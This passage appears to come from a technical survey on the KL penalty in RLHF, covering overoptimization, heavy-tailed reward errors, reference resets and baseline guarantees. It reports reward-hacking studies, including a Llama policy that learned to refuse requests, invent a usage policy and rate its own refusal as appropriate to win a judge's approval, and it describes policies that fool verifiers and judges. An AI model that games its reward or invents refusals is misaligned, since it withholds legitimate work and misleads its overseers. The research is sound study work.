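The KL half of the bound comes from a standard inequality, which limits the gain from K nats to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K), which is the square root in Gao's curves. The data half comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

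The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and going from 6 nats to 10, the two levels that Ziegler and colleagues used, takes about 55 times as many. A developer can't calculate an absolute limit from the law, because nobody knows p for a real model.

True quality falls only if the proxy overestimates the true reward of the responses it scores highly, which the bound alone doesn't imply. If the proxy equals the average true reward given the comparisons, its expected value under any policy equals the expected true reward, so optimizing it can't lower true quality on average.

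Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then applied best-of-n and also directly calculated the KL-penalized optimum on those responses. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. Log M alone fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, but did worse for the larger ones. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking.

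These are the best results possible with each proxy, because the researchers found the peak using gold reward. They did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

### Full training runs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies and used a newer gold model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summaries of online posts to the summaries in the dataset.

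| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (the reference) | 17.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 31.6% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 62.9% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| The same with a corrected reward model | 73.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 89.6% |

Every penalized policy in the table beat its reference by a wide margin, with one exception. On a chatbot task, the smallest model scored 12.4% after DPO, against 12.5% for its reference. The table is still good evidence that ordinary training, stopped at a sensible point, improves average quality.

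The last row shows how much lower quality was with the uncorrected reward model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift. A reward model too simple to reproduce people's judgments exactly will make some errors, and training keeps them small on responses that the supervised model often gives. Once the policy gives different responses, it would be better for the errors to be small on those instead. Even unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's responses wouldn't fix this. The correction retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. Part of the improvement came from moving the reference at the same time. Tuning β improved the ordinary method too, but never enough to match the corrected one.

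A gold score that never falls during training is weak evidence that quality is still rising, because the gold model can be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. Policies trained against small judges that score without reasoning showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy scores and falling gold scores. Policies trained against judges that reason first kept improving on the gold score as well, but one of them, a Llama model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then assess its own refusal as appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

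### Direct preference methods

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones, and for all three methods the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as Gao's formula.

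With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as further training moved them away from the reference. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, declined less, and with the largest model it declined little or not at all. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these statistics did not reveal the decline.

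Correcting for response length, a well-known bias in preference data, changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, direct methods and best-of-n selection. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round of retraining helps less than the last.

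### Errors that the penalty does not see

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes proxy reward models that rank some responses correctly and others in reverse. When the errors are among the highest-scoring responses, the win rate can look acceptable at a small divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly still comes close to the best possible result at moderate divergence. In this analysis, β determines the divergence regardless of the proxy's errors, so two runs with the same divergence can differ greatly in true quality.

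A reward model can also be inaccurate within a given KL distance of the reference model and accurate beyond it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty at several weights with a method that models which responses the reward model's training data cover. That method avoided overoptimization at larger divergences than those at which the KL penalty failed. Changing the reward can also help. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a method that hedges against errors in the reward, with no explicit KL penalty, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard algorithms and 0.79 for a more pessimistic hedging method.

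When a program checks the answers, as in much current training for mathematics and coding, the effect of the penalty can be calculated exactly. This program, called a verifier, typically gives a reward of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to any other. The optimal policy keeps the relative odds that the reference gave to any two responses with the same reward. Suppose 30% of the reference's responses to a task are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 60% are wrong and rejected. With β near zero, 75% of the optimal policy's responses are correct and 25% are wrong but accepted. This is a clear gain if an accepted wrong answer is no worse than a rejected one. If an accepted wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the reference was already harmful on balance, and the optimal policy is 2.5 times as harmful.

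*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this pull toward the reference's proportions can do harm. In one setting, training on many prompts together had reduced the share of exploits. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 undid the reduction, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, unpenalized training steeply raised the share of exploits, so the same pull would help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

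### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

The KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. For any such reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

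The proof builds the policy. Pick a high threshold t, which the reference exceeds with a tiny probability p. Raise that probability to c/t, for some constant c, and keep the reference's proportions above and below the threshold. Rewards above t now contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises, while the contribution to the average stays at least c. Since c can be any number, the gain has no limit.

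If rewards under the reference model follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, the mean reward is 2 and rewards above t average 2t. A reward above one million then has probability 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds about 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000, or 20, to the mean. The KL divergence from the reference model is 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁷), less a small correction, or about 0.00015 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence.

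| Threshold | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 20 | 0.08 |
| A million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| A billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.0000002 |

For comparison, if the reward had an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is light-tailed, a gain of 20 would take at least 17 nats of KL divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, no value of β helps, because the penalized objective can grow without limit and has no best policy.

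If the tail consists of errors and true reward is light-tailed, the new policy is hardly better than the reference, because Kwa and colleagues also proved that any increase in the mean of a light-tailed quantity approaches zero as the divergence does. "Catastrophic" here means that all the apparent progress is false, and the policy need not be much worse than the reference. It can be much worse if harm is heavy-tailed, since the same construction then raises expected harm without limit while the divergence stays close to zero.

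Training may not end up at such a policy. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and their distribution can resemble a heavy-tailed one only over some range. Many policies with higher divergence also have high reward, and which policy training finds depends on how it proceeds. Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but it causes other errors when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks.

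In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives large likelihood ratios more weight. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio over the new model's outputs. In the middle row of the table, it is about 4.6 nats, roughly 30,000 times the KL divergence. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the expected reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, using Rényi divergence also kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

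### Light tails and the question of independence

Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty can improve true quality. If the proxy is true reward plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, the optimal policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. At β = 0.5, mean true reward rises by 2 and mean proxy reward by 4, at a divergence of 4 nats. With an error-free proxy, the same divergence would raise mean true reward by about 2.8.

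Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and add about 0.02 to the mean reward. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. The tests didn't cover other reward sources, and the search reached only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

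It is much harder to believe that errors are independent of quality, because true reward did begin to fall in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the two are dependent, since optimizing a policy toward outputs with large errors may also bring out features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones didn't.

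Weaker conditions than independence aren't enough. In one counterexample, the proxy's error averages zero at every level of true quality. True reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Almost all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold are then mediocre ones with a large positive error, because large errors are far more common than outstanding responses. The true reward of the responses above the threshold averages no more than about 1, however high the threshold is.

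### Stability compared with training without a reference

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from removing the reference while keeping everything else the same. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models to summarize posts with either the KL penalty or a bonus for entropy, the variety of the model's outputs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with the entropy bonus overoptimized quickly at all three model sizes, whatever the size of the bonus, while the runs with the KL penalty remained stable.

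Lower learning rates helped only some of the models. At a tenth of the original rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter middle model overoptimized at every setting and never beat its supervised starting point, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

When the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. But the entropy bonus is larger for responses to which the policy assigns lower probability, so drifting into improbable text raises the reward. Restricting the size of each update did not make up for this. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it penalized variety, stopped the collapse in the smallest model but not in the mid-sized one.

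Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once, on a single task, so the odd behavior of the middle model could partly be chance. Still, the collapses were large and consistent, and they are good evidence that a well-tuned KL penalty prevents a kind of runaway overoptimization that other common regularizers don't. KL-penalized runs also overoptimized when the penalty's weight was too low.

### A defense against broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning

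The penalty has also worked well in a setting without a reward model. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by suggesting self-harm to someone who asks about everyday life. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

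Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers. In some runs they added a KL penalty toward the original model, with weight 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, on general questions and on questions from the same field as the training data.

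| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misbehavior by 90 to 92% and made incoherent answers much rarer. The remaining rates were still 5 to 28 times the original model's 0.08%. Each figure comes from a single run, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

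The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. On algebra problems in which the usual operators swap meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, while the penalized model stayed at 0 to 1%. The penalty did no damage on questions in Faroese, and in a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics it lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. Mixing in a small amount of carefully chosen safety data reduced general misbehavior by 94% on average and still let the model learn the altered algebra. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the KL defense is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty lets the misbehavior spread again.

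The penalty works well here because the original model is already safe on these questions, and training on the new data moves it away from that behavior. The goal is to stay close to the original model, which doesn't require an accurate proxy. RLHF, by contrast, aims to improve on the reference model, and every improvement depends on the reward model.

### Delaying overoptimization and excluding it

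An advantage of a fixed penalty over early stopping is that it gives training a point to converge to. If the optimum for a given β lies before the peak in true reward, a run that converges to it will not overoptimize, however long it continues. If the optimum lies beyond the peak, the penalty only delays the decline. True reward rises, peaks and then falls as the policy approaches the optimum, while proxy reward rises throughout.

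The training objective doesn't show which case applies. The position of the peak depends on the reward model's errors, and the experiments that located it all used a gold model or a separate judge. A developer with neither can choose a large β and accept a smaller improvement, but can't tell from the proxy reward or the divergence how large β must be. A β that worked before may also fail with a new reward model or another training method. Even policies with equal proxy reward can differ in true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference gave higher true reward than a single run with a correspondingly weaker penalty.

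The same β also applies to every prompt. True quality in the three-response example peaks at a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, while the gold-model experiments, which averaged over many prompts, covered divergences of several nats. A β tuned to the average peak would let the policy move far past the peak on a prompt like the one in the example.

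## What happens when the reference model is replaced or the penalty dropped

The second premise of the safety argument is that training keeps the new model near the reference. The penalty only discourages divergence, so a large enough reward can still move the model far from the reference. Many recent training runs also replace the reference partway through or omit the penalty.

### A price instead of a limit

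A constraint on KL divergence would rule out every policy more than a set number of nats from the reference, whatever its reward. The penalty instead subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence, so the optimal policy can move further from the reference if the reward is large enough. Suppose the reference gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, and the reward model gives that kind a bonus over all others. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 raises its probability to 6.9%, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. With the same β, a bonus of 1 raises it to 99.6%, at 4.6 nats. A developer choosing β can't know in advance how large a bonus the reward model will give to an exploit that hasn't yet been found in training.

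Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives their rule:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{next}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

Clipping limits the change in β to at most 2% per update. A tenfold increase therefore takes at least 117 updates, during which a policy that has found an exploit can keep moving. If the policy is closer to the reference than the target, β falls until the policy moves out. Training therefore aims for the target distance but doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within it. The main benefit is that runs with different random seeds end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. According to Lambert, practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty.

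### Estimating and clipping the divergence

Training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses. A common estimate, K3, takes each sampled token and computes

$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

from the two models' probabilities for that token. It is never negative, and it is correct on average if the tokens come from the current model. But training usually generates a large batch and then updates the model several times, so most of the tokens come from a slightly older version.

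*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an open-weight model, describes a problem with K3. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%, ρ is 1,000, and K3 pushes the token's log-probability back up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek's researchers multiply K3 by the current model's probability for the token divided by the older version's. When those two probabilities are nearly equal, the weight in this example drops to log 1,000, or about 6.9. The researchers found that without this correction, noisy updates build up and make the model's outputs worse.

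Some training code also clips the log of each response's likelihood ratio at a threshold τ so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping changes the objective by up to β times the average amount clipped off, and that more data does not remove this error.

With clipping, the penalty on any response is at most βτ, which is 0.5 units of reward when β = 0.05 and τ = 10. An exploit might have a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward 1 unit above every other response. Under the exact penalty, always producing it would incur a penalty of 1.38 units, and the optimal policy gives it a probability of only 0.05%. The optimal policy under the clipped penalty produces it almost every time.

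Tang and colleagues suggest a threshold for clipping the log ratios that balances sampling noise against the error from clipping. For 1,000 prompts with eight responses each, at 95% confidence, their rule clips the largest 13% of the log ratios. These include the ratios for the responses that have gained the most probability relative to the reference, and those responses matter most for safety.

### What a reset does to the penalty

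As a policy moves away from its reference, the penalty grows and progress slows. Some recipes then reset the reference, which means copying the latest model and measuring divergence from the copy. If training fully solves each stage, the closed-form solution applies each time with the previous result as the reference:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

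Running k stages with weight β therefore gives the same result as running one stage with weight β/k. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation.

In the earlier example, the reference gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, β is 0.1 and the bonus is 0.2. One stage multiplies the odds of that kind of response by e², or about 7.4. Five stages, each using the previous stage's model as its reference, multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same as a single stage with β = 0.02.

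| Stage | Probability of the favored response | KL from this stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

No stage ends more than 0.42 nats from its own reference, and the five divergences add up to less than 1 nat. The final model is still 4.56 nats from the original, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Someone monitoring only the divergence from the current reference would see it shrink in the last two stages, when the favored response already had most of the probability. With enough fully solved stages, the policy ends up giving only the responses with the highest proxy reward, whatever the value of β.

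### Why resets can still improve true reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resets did better than a smaller β, although by this formula they should not. In its experiments, models were trained to summarize online posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model stood in for true reward. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 with no resets. After 1,200 steps their proxy rewards were similar, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering β on a matching schedule also helped, but not as much.

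The table shows how often the gold model ranked a policy's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries, with β tuned for each method.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Two runs that reached the same optimum would have the same true reward, so the difference must come from how training proceeds before it gets there. The researchers propose that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to a response changes its score a lot, while true quality changes more gradually. Within each stage, proxy reward rose quickly and leveled off. Training beyond that point moved the policy to flatter regions, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's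 own responses. The reset then anchored the next stage in that flatter region, whereas lowering β leaves the anchor at the original model.

Their measurements support this account, but the supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it does not exclude flat regions where the reward model is wrong. The advantage of resets also disappeared in a second task, general instruction following judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the fixed reference won 52.8% of comparisons and resets won 49.2%. With smaller models, the two methods were about equal.

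### When the best responses become rare

Huang and colleagues give another argument for resets, which is that training may not reach the optimum in a reasonable time without them. The exact optimum always makes the highest-reward response more likely, but they prove that training with a fixed reference can make it much less likely for a very long time, even while average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse, where coverage means how readily the model produces a best response.

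The first training step can lower the probability of the best response even as it raises the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 80%, and a third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 10%. The average reward is 0.82. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most such training, raises each response's log-odds score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. That is 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best response and 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the second-best, which gains probability so fast that the best response loses some. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero while the trained model still matches the reference.

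The loss in the previous example is small and temporary, unlike in a case that Huang and colleagues construct. There, the reference model gives a best response at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would find one. During training, the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens at every penalty weight β that eventually lets training get close to the maximum reward. To get within ε of the maximum, β must be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost vanished.

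Resets avoid the problem because β can stay large, which makes each stage a short, easy step. If every stage ends close enough to its own optimum, on most prompts each model in the sequence gives a best response at least half as often as the original did. This condition is strict. For five stages and a reference that gives a best response one time in six, the theorem requires each stage to end within about 0.00004 nats of its optimum, but common recipes take only one to four gradient steps on each batch. The full guarantees for specific algorithms also assume a simplified model whose learned features stay fixed.

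In this theory, the "best" response is the one that scores highest on the reward used in training. If that response is an exploit, then by the same theorem, resets keep it available and make the policy converge to it. The result is therefore a good argument for resets only if the reward is reliable.

### Recipes for reasoning models

Reasoning models train largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and developers disagree about whether this training needs a reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describe resetting the reference model. Lambert describes two 2026 recipes without a KL penalty, GLM-5 and TMax. Lambert helped develop TMax, which trains agents to work in a computer terminal.

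| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Kept, with the reference periodically replaced by the latest model | Over thousands of steps the policy can move far from the first reference |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Kept at β = 0.0001, with resets when scores fall or stall | The penalty stabilizes training but comes to dominate it if the reference stays fixed |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept, with a different strength for each domain | Some domains, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none |
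| GLM-5 | Dropped | Faster improvement |
| TMax | Dropped | A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward |

NVIDIA's researchers respond to the case for dropping the penalty by observing that it often concerns models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. Their own model could already do so, and they found that the penalty kept its outputs varied. In one run, a reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. At β = 0.0001, though, the penalty can affect the course of training but can't hold a fully trained model near its reference, because a difference of 0.01 in the reward that the optimizer receives would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

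Sources disagree about whether Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a KL penalty. Lambert lists it among the recipes with no penalty and no reference model, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it among those that kept the penalty. The disagreement may arise because, according to Huang and colleagues' analysis, Kimi K2's training objective has no separate KL term but compares the new model's probabilities with those of the most recent policy. This has an effect similar to a penalty whose reference model is constantly reset.

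Dropping the reference also saves computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the reference has to process every generated response in full. Lambert adds that for agents that take many turns, the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the model being trained and the copy that generates its data. Newer methods therefore limit divergence from that copy, but because the copy is updated throughout training, they do nothing to keep the model near the original.

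Whether dropping the penalty is safe depends heavily on the reward. The researchers who tested resets on summaries also trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a small language model with access to the correct solution judged them in others. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
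|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a program checked the answers, dropping the penalty hurt neither model and helped the smaller one. With a judge the policy could fool, the larger model ended up far worse than its starting point without the penalty, but improved on that starting point with it. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that learned to describe objects to a listener model. Without the penalty, reward was higher late in training, but the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and did worse in the final evaluation.

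Even with a reliable reward, the penalty can fail to prevent performance from declining. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its score on competition problems outside the training set peaked, then continued training with that best checkpoint as the reference. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed a decline in performance, while a weight of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. When they used the base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

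Raising the penalty weight sharply reduced the divergence from the new model to the reference, but the divergence from the reference to the new model stayed much larger. This pattern is consistent with the new model having dropped many of the reference's ways of solving problems, which the penalty only weakly discourages. To counter this, ARMOR adds a correct solution sampled from the reference to each group of training responses.

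### Keeping the original as a separate baseline

Once the reference changes, the penalty no longer measures distance from the model the developer tested. In the five-stage example, suppose tests had shown that the original model gives harmful responses at most 0.1% of the time. The final model's divergence from the original is 4.56 nats, so the rare-event bound allows a harmful response rate of up to about 74%. If that divergence were only 0.42 nats, the largest in any one stage, the bound would be about 11%.

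A later checkpoint can't automatically replace the original model as the trusted baseline. The ARMOR experiments used the best model so far on competition mathematics as the reference, but doing well at mathematics is little evidence of whether that model gave more harmful advice than the one training started from. If the aim is to be no worse than the original, the developer has to keep a frozen copy of it, whatever reference the penalty uses. Periodically measuring the new model's divergence from that copy on a sample of prompts takes much less compute than running the copy on every training response. The developer can also give both models the same prompts and compare the quality and harm of their responses, which works even if the new model was trained without a reference.

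## Regularizers that come with a guarantee relative to the reference model

The KL penalty depends only on how far the new model has moved from the reference model, whether or not any evidence supports the move. Other regularizers account for uncertainty in the reward, and some turn the reference model into a baseline in the formal sense. They rely on pessimism, valuing a policy at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

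*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general approach to learning from a fixed dataset, which is to find a lower bound on each policy's value and choose the policy with the highest lower bound. This approach doesn't by itself guarantee that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. Suppose we can tell from the data that the reference's true reward is between 0.2 and 0.9, and that another policy's is exactly 0.3. The other policy is chosen because its lower bound is 0.3 and the reference's is only 0.2, even though the reference could be three times as good.

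Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by bounding the gain over the baseline instead. Write V(π) for a policy's expected true reward. Let L(π) be a quantity that never exceeds the true gain V(π) − V(π_ref) and equals zero for the reference itself. If π̂ is the policy that maximizes L, then

$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.$$

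In the example, the other policy's gain could be as low as −0.6, so the learner keeps the reference. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism. It uses the same idea as Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret, but also works with neural networks.

The algorithm trains two networks, a critic and an actor, against each other. The critic is trained to estimate future returns in a way that fits the data but makes the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline policy that collected the data. The actor changes the new policy to do well under that estimate. A weight sets how closely the critic must fit the data. The guarantee holds for a wide range of weights, up to a statistical error that shrinks with more data. At a weight of zero, the algorithm imitates the baseline. On a simulated hopping robot, it beat the baseline at weights spanning three orders of magnitude,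 while ordinary pessimism did so only within a narrow range.

The algorithm did badly on recordings of human demonstrations. It scored 53.1 on one task where the demonstrators scored 207.8, and 0.1 on another where they scored 86.1. None of the competing methods beat the demonstrators either. The proof requires that the networks can represent the demonstrators' behavior, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that theirs could not. Fine-tuning a language model meets this requirement if the baseline is the reference model, since training starts from it, but not if the baseline is the people whom the reference model imitates.

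### The coverage coefficient

A lower bound on the true gain in fine-tuning needs a limit on how much the reward error can grow as the policy changes. The coverage coefficient supplies one. It is the new policy's average likelihood ratio:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Divide the policy's probability for a response by the reference model's, and average this ratio over the policy's own responses. The average equals 1 for the reference and is higher for every other policy. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence (some papers halve it). A response that has become 1,000 times likelier counts as 1,000 in this average but only as 6.9 in the KL divergence, which uses the ratio's natural logarithm.

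Let e(y) be a response's reward error (proxy minus true reward), and let σₑ be its standard deviation over the reference's responses. The growth in average error can be written as an average over the reference's responses of (π/π_ref − 1) × e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

$$\text{growth in reward error}\;\le\;\sigma_e\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

Fitting a reward model to comparisons of the reference model's responses makes σₑ small. The square root measures how much less accurate the reward model can be when a different policy produces the responses. In the three-response example, where the reward model overrates a dangerous answer by 5 and makes no other errors, σₑ is 0.158.

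| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.03 | 0.27 | 5.1 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.09 | 5.0 | 642 |
| Growth in reward error | 0.04 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Largest growth the coverage allows | 0.05 | 0.32 | 4.00 |
| Proxy gain minus that limit | 0.01 | −0.11 | −2.26 |

The limit is almost exact at the two lower penalty weights. The last row is a lower bound on the true gain, and it is positive only at β = 1, where the policy is better than the reference.

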